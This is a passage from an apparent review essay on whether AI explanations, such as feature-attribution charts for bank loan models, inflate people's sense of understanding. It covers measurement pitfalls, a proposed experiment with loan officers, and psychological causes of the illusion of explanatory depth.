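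Dividing each change by its standard deviation puts ratings and test scores in the same unit, but it doesn't show whether felt understanding matches actual understanding, because a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. Ratings and scores could each rise by half a standard deviation even if the test questions were far easier than the tasks people thought they could do.

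Anchored scales help because each level describes what a person can do. With Chromik and colleagues' scale, for example, a researcher could ask people who chose 4 to rank the features by importance, and ask people who chose 7 whether self-employment matters equally for applicants with good and bad credit. The researcher could count how many failed the test for the level they chose. Chromik and colleagues instead gave everyone the same prediction test.

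A simpler method is to ask people to predict how many of 8 questions they will get right. If an officer says 5 and gets 3, she has overestimated herself by two questions. She should see a couple of sample questions first, because otherwise she may misjudge the test rather than her understanding. If she expects to choose between "approve" and "reject" but has to choose among five ranges of risk, she could easily do worse than she predicted even if she knows exactly how well she understands the model.

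Researchers can ask for another estimate after the test, before people see their results. If the officer now says 3, trying to answer the questions was enough to correct her estimate. If she still says 5, she probably needs to see her mistakes.

### Guessing, difficulty and luck

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare because guessing earns more on some tests than on others. One correction is to calculate how far people got from guessing to a perfect score:

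(correct answers − answers expected from guessing) / (number of questions − answers expected from guessing)

In the online loan study, people got a third of the questions right, which was 13 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Hong and Roth's participants got 63 per cent right with explanations, but guessing would have got them 50 per cent, so they were only 27 per cent of the way. Correcting for guessing reduces the difference between the two studies from 30 points to 14.

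This correction doesn't account for shortcuts that beat guessing, such as assuming that a model will repeat its first answer. Hong and Roth counted how often their language-model predictors used this shortcut. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, a brief justification from GPT-4 made the weaker predictor 30 percentage points less likely to predict the same answer for follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written, but made almost no difference for the "if" questions. Counting repeated answers can show whether an explanation stops people from relying on this shortcut, which overall accuracy might not reveal.

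The gap also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who is 75 per cent sure of every answer is overconfident by 20 points on a test where she gets 55 per cent right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where she gets 90 per cent right. A finding that people are overconfident by 20 points therefore depends on the test used.

Very easy questions can make a justified rise in confidence look inflated. Hong and Roth describe follow-up questions so similar to the original that many people answered them correctly before seeing an explanation. The explanation then supported what they already thought, which could raise their confidence, but their accuracy had little room to improve.

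Giving different groups different questions can also make their overall scores misleading. Shiffrin and colleagues give an example from Canada in the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families, both in Quebec and in the other provinces. In Canada as a whole they had fewer, because 85 per cent of them lived in Quebec, where families in both language groups were smaller. Similarly, people given explanations could do better on both easy and hard loans but worse overall, if they happened to get more of the hard ones.

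Luck can also make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Suppose 100 officers each answer ten questions, with a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right, and are 50 per cent sure of every answer. About 17 of them will get three or fewer right, averaging 2.6, and will look overconfident by 24 points. About 17 others will get seven or more right and look underconfident by as much. If everyone took another such test, both groups would average about five.

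Regression to the mean can produce at least part of the Dunning–Kruger effect. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average. A researcher who groups people by their scores will put many of the unlucky ones among the weakest performers, where they look overconfident because their scores understate what they know. To avoid this, the researcher can use half the questions to sort people into groups and the other half to measure their overconfidence.

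Ratings also regress to the mean. If researchers recruit only people who first rate their understanding at 6 or 7, the average will probably fall the second time, even without an illusion. But regression to the mean doesn't explain a fall in the average across all participants, as in the loan study, because people with unusually low first ratings should tend to give higher ratings the second time.

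### A design that can test all three claims

Suppose a bank wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers understand its model. Researchers show 200 officers the same 16 past applications with the model's decisions. The officers see two sample questions, then predict how many of 20 new cases they will get right.

The researchers then randomly assign half of the officers to study the 16 applications again with explanations, and the other half to study them for the same time without explanations. Everyone predicts their score again, then takes the same test on the 20 new cases. For each case, they answer "approve" or "reject" and say how sure they are, from 50 to 100 per cent. Nobody sees explanations during the test, because an explanation could give away the answer.

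Random assignment makes large initial differences between groups unlikely. Sieker and colleagues instead ran the conditions with and without explanations as two separate experiments. Both used the same items, but differences between the two groups of participants could still have affected the ratings.

The officers without explanations also predict their scores twice and take a second look at the applications, so they provide a control for both. Suppose these are the averages:

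| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First predicted score | 12 | 12 |
| Second predicted score | 11 | 15 |
| Actual score | 12 | 13 |

The predicted score rose by three questions with explanations and fell by one without them, so the explanations raised felt understanding by four. They raised actual understanding by one, so the inflation is three questions out of 20, or 15 percentage points.

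The researchers can use the officers' confidence in each answer to make a second estimate of each group's gap. They can also calculate each group's Brier score and check whether officers were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If the officers' real accuracy varies by about 10 points from person to person, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between the groups would be about four points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large benefit from explanations, but not a two-point benefit like the one Hong and Roth found.

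The researchers can use a pilot test to choose the 20 cases, picking ones that officers without explanations get right roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, so that scores can rise or fall. Some cases should require information that the explanations left out, since people often don't notice when it is missing. In others, common sense should give the wrong answer.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five language models predicted another model's behaviour with and without its explanations. After the model was trained to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong. Explanations could likewise help new loan officers but mislead experienced ones. The researchers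 could first use a few separate questions to sort officers by how well they already predict the model, then report the results for each group.

Mueller and colleagues suggest following prediction tasks with interviews. If an officer correctly predicts a rejection, an interviewer can ask why she expected it, and may find that she was right for the wrong reason.

They also point out that taking part in an experiment makes people explain things to themselves. In the loan study, 69 per cent of the online participants and 85 per cent of the moderated ones agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their understanding. An officer who has to predict her score twice and rate her confidence 20 times may notice gaps in her understanding she would have missed at work, so the experiment could underestimate the inflation. To check this, the researchers could give another group of officers the explanations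 during a normal week at work and not mention a test until the week is over.

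## Causes of the illusion and which ones AI explanations set off

A bank can test whether AI explanations inflate loan officers' sense of understanding by comparing officers who see explanations with officers who don't. But this comparison can't show the cause, which the bank needs to know to choose a remedy. If officers mistake information on a chart in front of them for something they remember, they need practice without the chart. If they don't notice what the chart leaves out, a list of what is missing would help more.

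Gaviria and Corredor note that psychologists still haven't agreed on what causes the illusion. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on things like zippers and toilets, and the causes may be different when people read about an AI model.

### Mistaking what a model uses for how it works

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. The best test of this is a pair of experiments in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. In the first, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices shown in pictures. Half saw the devices whole, and half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed parts. Ratings were lower with exposed parts for every device except a spray bottle, where they barely differed.

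The pictures may have made students think about mechanisms, but a student who didn't recognize two of the six pieces also had a good reason to give a lower rating, because she had found a gap in her knowledge. The second experiment, with 381 students, therefore had no pictures. Before rating each device, some students judged whether a statement about what something is for was true or false, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Others judged a statement about a mechanism, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the statements concerned the 41 devices.

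Students who had judged statements about mechanisms gave an average rating of 4.84, compared with 5.10 for those who had judged statements about purposes. A group that saw no statements averaged 5.11, which suggests that people think about what a device does unless prompted to think about how it works. But the effect was only a quarter of a point, and the statements about mechanisms were harder, so they may just have lowered students' confidence. Neither experiment tested what the students knew.

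A feature attribution can cause the same confusion because it names features without giving the mechanism. A loan officer who reads that debts lowered an applicant's score by 25 points knows that the model used debts, but not how it combines them with income. Many of Elsayed and Verheyen's students gave this kind of answer, without a mechanism, when they tried to explain ChatGPT.

Nobody appears to have tested whether this confusion raises people's ratings of how well they understand an AI model. Researchers could ask some officers how features combine and others what the model is for, then see whether the first group rates its understanding lower. The confusion may not explain everything, because Chromik and colleagues told people that the top rating meant understanding how features interact, and ratings still rose after people saw the explanations.

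Showing people the mechanism doesn't always make them more modest, either. John-Mathews's points table gave the complete scoring rule and raised both ratings and test scores. Seeing the mechanism probably lowers ratings mainly when people realize they can't follow it.

### Thinking about the gist

Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) proposed that people overrate their understanding because they think too abstractly. For example, they think about what a pen is for instead of concrete details such as the ball and the ink. In one of their experiments, people's ratings of their understanding fell less when they were asked how the parts of a pen enable it to work than when they were asked how a pen works. But this difference could also arise because the longer question is clearer.

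In another experiment, people first wrote about either why or how they do things such as driving a car or backing up a computer. Writing about why should encourage abstract thinking. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, this task affected how far people's ratings of their understanding later fell, but not their first ratings. This is awkward for the theory, because if abstract thinking makes people overrate their understanding, it should raise their first ratings.

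Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested the idea indirectly. Earlier research had found that people who feel powerful think more abstractly, so they should also show a larger illusion if abstract thinking contributes to it. The researchers ran three preregistered studies with 607 people in total and measured abstract thinking in two of them.

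In one of those two, 202 people imagined either having the power to choose among job applicants or badly needing a job themselves. They then chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of 25 activities, such as "getting organized" or "writing things down" for making a list. Finally, they rated their understanding of zippers and toilets, explained them and rated it again. The powerful group chose an average of 14.46 abstract descriptions, practically the same as the other group's 14.25. People who chose more abstract descriptions didn't lower their ratings more either (a correlation of −0.07).

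The other study measured how powerful 242 people generally felt. Those who felt more powerful did think slightly more abstractly, but abstract thinking again barely correlated with the fall in ratings. Across all three studies, feeling powerful had at most a very small effect on the illusion.

Five trained judges also rated people's explanations on the same seven-point scale. In the study of 242 people, the judges' average was 2.92, compared with people's first ratings of 4.22, so people overrated themselves by the judges' standard. In the study of 202, the judges' average was about 3.5, slightly above the first ratings of 3.38, yet people still lowered their ratings to 3.13. A theory that explains why ratings fall may therefore not explain why people overrate themselves.

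Körner and colleagues also examined the *p*-values in the 2010 paper. When an effect is real, statistically significant *p*-values tend to cluster near zero. When there is no effect, they spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, or bunch just under 0.05 if researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. The six main *p*-values from 2010 didn't cluster near zero, and their distribution was flatter than we would expect even from studies with only a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect. Six values can't prove that the effect doesn't exist, but they give little reason to believe in it.

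The broader theory behind the 2010 work has problems too. It predicts that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant, such as unlikely events or people they aren't close to. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, a replication by many laboratories, found only limited support for this. Making an event less likely had almost no effect (*d* = 0.03).

An AI explanation that gives only the gist, such as "The model considers your credit history and your ability to repay," could encourage abstract thinking. However, nobody appears to have measured how abstractly people think when they read such explanations.

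### A chart that stays on the screen

People can also mistake what they can see for what they remember, and Lawson's bicycle study is the best evidence for this. A loan officer usually has the chart explaining a decision on her screen while she considers it. If someone asks why the model rejected the applicant, she can glance at the longest red bar and answer. She may feel that she knows the reason, but an hour later she might not remember whether the debts or the late payments counted for more.

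Someone looking at a bicycle can see the chain and work out what it does, so she could answer most questions about the mechanism while the bicycle is there. Unlike the bicycle, the chart doesn't show the mechanism. An officer can study it and still not know how the model would treat a surgeon with the same debts, so she can overrate her understanding of the model even with the chart in front of her.

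Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher first ratings to devices with a larger share of visible parts, but students who saw the inside of a stapler gave lower ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so people may have rated them higher because they are simpler.

Nobody appears to have tested whether keeping an AI explanation in view inflates felt understanding, though the experiment would be easy. All the officers would study the same charts, then rate their understanding and predict new cases, half with the charts still in view and half without. If the officers without the charts gave lower ratings but predicted just as well, keeping the charts in view would have raised confidence without improving understanding.

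### Busy memory and quick impressions

Properly judging how well you understand something means trying to recall the steps. Someone who is busy or in a hurry may go by a quick impression instead. Gaviria and Corredor tested this with 255 students in Colombia, who rated their understanding of eight events in the country's history, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla movement.

Before each rating, the students memorized a pattern of coloured squares. One group had an easy pattern and unlimited time to give the rating. The other had to memorize a harder pattern and two nonsense syllables, and had four seconds to give the rating. Each student then explained one event and rated it again.

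Ratings fell by 0.99 points on average. They fell about a third of a point more in the group with the harder task than in the group with the easier one, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). In an exploratory analysis, ratings fell more among students who did worse on the memory tasks, with correlations of −0.23 in the easy group and −0.26 in the hard one. This fits the idea that people need working memory to judge their understanding. But the memory score also included attention checks, so careless students could have scored badly and also given careless ratings.

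More reflective students showed a smaller illusion. The researchers measured reflectiveness with arithmetic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people answer that the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. Each additional correct answer went with a fall in self-rated understanding about 0.35 points smaller, though this is also only a correlation.

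People can quickly come to feel that they understand something, or can do it, after seeing material that teaches them almost nothing. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane and became more confident that they could land one safely. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another experiment, people felt they understood findings about the brain better when they saw brain images than when they saw a bar graph with the same information.

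AI explanations could set off the illusion in both ways. A loan officer who has to read 20 features while a customer waits may have little attention left for judging what she understands. A chatbot's reply is easy to read no matter how busy she is. *Irresponsible Counselors* proposes that chatbots set off the illusion by arranging reasons and consequences in a neat chain, using examples close to the reader's life and writing in a confident tone, but it doesn't test this.

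The studies that added a language model's text to charts come closer to testing the effect of easy reading. The text raised how well people felt they understood, but it also added information, so the studies can't show how much of the rise came from easy reading. A better test would give people the same facts in fluent and clumsy prose. A busy display could instead lower people's confidence, as Cheng and colleagues suspected their chart did.

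Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, use the distinction between quick and careful thinking to interpret an experiment with 200 people. Participants classified prices with an AI's help, and some also saw which features had influenced its advice. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer cases in which people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible, which in turn were linked to more of these mistakes. Quick thinking could explain the mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this because the researchers didn't vary how busy people were.

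### No sign that an explanation is incomplete

Rozenblit and Keil also attributed the illusion to explanations having no clear end point. The evidence for this from psychology is indirect, though Wilson and Marsh's results suggest that noticing big omissions lowers people's ratings.

AI displays rarely help people notice what an explanation leaves out. A chart with six bars looks complete, and it doesn't show the officer that a bar's length might change for another applicant. The closest evidence from AI comes from Xuan and colleagues, whose participants were usually wrong about what an explanation left out but hardly less confident.

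That shows people overlooking the limits of an explanation, but not that overlooking them makes people feel they understand more, because the researchers didn't vary how clearly the explanations marked their limits. They could test this by adding a line to some of the charts, such as "This chart does not show how the features affect one another." If the line lowered people's ratings of their own understanding but not their test scores, the missing end point would be part of the cause.

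People may notice more gaps when they have to think of questions themselves. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people asked their own questions about an algorithm and received answers. Most rated their understanding the same afterwards, while four rated it higher and six lower. One of those six was at first convinced by the system but later felt that "there's something missing from my point of view". So explanations don't always make people feel they understand more. But nine people became more confident in their decisions, which could be a problem even if they didn't feel they understood the algorithm better.

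### Few occasions to explain

If people overrate their understanding partly because they seldom have to explain things, people with more practice at explaining should judge their understanding more accurately. Among the Colombian students, ratings fell about half a point less for those who had taken university courses on the country's history. These students may have had to write more explanations of it, or they may just have known more.

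Expertise doesn't reliably protect people, however. Gaviria and Corredor cite a 2016 study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday things such as Wi-Fi. Graduates who studied thermodynamics have probably explained it more often than Wi-Fi, so past practice isn't enough to prevent the illusion. They may have forgotten details they could once explain.

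AI products rarely ask their users to explain anything. A bank's software gives the officer reasons without asking for hers, and a chatbot will usually explain a topic as many times as she likes without checking whether she could explain it herself. Several studies have found that people rate their understanding of an AI system lower after trying to explain it, and experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues show that rating twice doesn't fully account for the drop.

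This is good evidence that explaining an AI system makes people more modest about how well they understand it, but weaker evidence that a lack of practice made them overconfident. Aspirin can relieve a headache, for example, without a lack of aspirin having caused it. To test whether practice matters, researchers could have some officers explain a few decisions each week for several months, then introduce a new model and see whether they overrate their understanding of it less than their colleagues do.

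### An explanation that nobody reads

People might also feel that they understand something because they know where to find an explanation. Rabb, Fernbach and Sloman (2019) argue that people store detailed causal knowledge about only a few subjects, and that for most others they store a rough outline with markers showing that the details are available in other people's heads or in the world. Someone who mistakes these markers for the details will feel she knows things that she would have to look up.

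In four web experiments with nearly 700 people, Sloman and Rabb found that people feel they understand something better when they learn that others understand it (Brown University, 2016). For example, people claimed to understand an invented phenomenon, such as a newly discovered rock, better if they read that scientists fully understood it. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the same effect in China, again without giving people any explanation. Since the phenomena were new to them, people couldn't have been remembering something they had learned.

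With AI, the trigger could be as simple as a button labelled "Why this decision?" Ostinelli and colleagues tested a very similar case and found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed they could get an explanation of how it works, even if they never read one. This false sense of understanding could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

The result separates the effect of an explanation's presence from the effect of its content. In most studies, people who read an explanation also learn that the system has one, and either could raise their ratings. When nobody reads the explanation, its content can't affect the ratings. Some of the rise in other studies may therefore be unrelated to the content of the charts and diagrams.

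To separate the effect of having an explanation available from the effect of reading it, researchers could compare how three groups rate their own understanding. One group would hear nothing about an explanation, another would see a button for opening it but not press it, and the third would read it. If their average ratings were 4.0, 4.5 and 5.2, the button alone would add 0.5 points and reading would add another 0.7. But reading could also lower ratings. An officer who feels reassured by the button may press it, find a chart she can't follow, and realize that she understands less than she thought.

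Ostinelli and colleagues argue that access to an explanation makes people feel empowered, and that this feeling, rather than confusion between available knowledge and their own, creates the sense of understanding. They found that the effect depended on how much people expected the explanation to help them use the algorithm more effectively. This fits empowerment better, because it isn't obvious why usefulness should matter if people simply mistook available knowledge for their own.

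### Ranking the causes by evidence from AI

The causes below are listed by how directly researchers have tested them with AI systems, so a cause near the bottom could still turn out to be important.

1. Having access to an explanation comes first, because researchers have changed people's belief about access and seen felt understanding of an algorithm rise. Why it rises is less certain.
2. Failing to notice that an explanation is incomplete comes next. Xuan and colleagues measured the failure directly, but nobody has shown that fixing it would lower felt understanding.
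3. Rarely having to explain has support from experiments in which explaining an AI system lowered ratings. These test a remedy more than a cause.
4. Easy, fluent presentation may explain why added text raises felt understanding, but the text also added information.
5. Mistaking the features a model uses for its mechanism has good experimental support for household devices. The evidence from AI is mostly people's own descriptions of how a system works.
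6. Keeping the explanation in view is a plausible cause because of the bicycle study, but it seems to be untested with AI.
7. A busy memory has only suggestive evidence even outside AI, and *Unveiling the hidden layer* uses a related idea only to interpret its results.
8. Abstract thinking comes last. The original evidence looks weak, two later studies found no link with the illusion, and nobody appears to have tested it with AI explanations.
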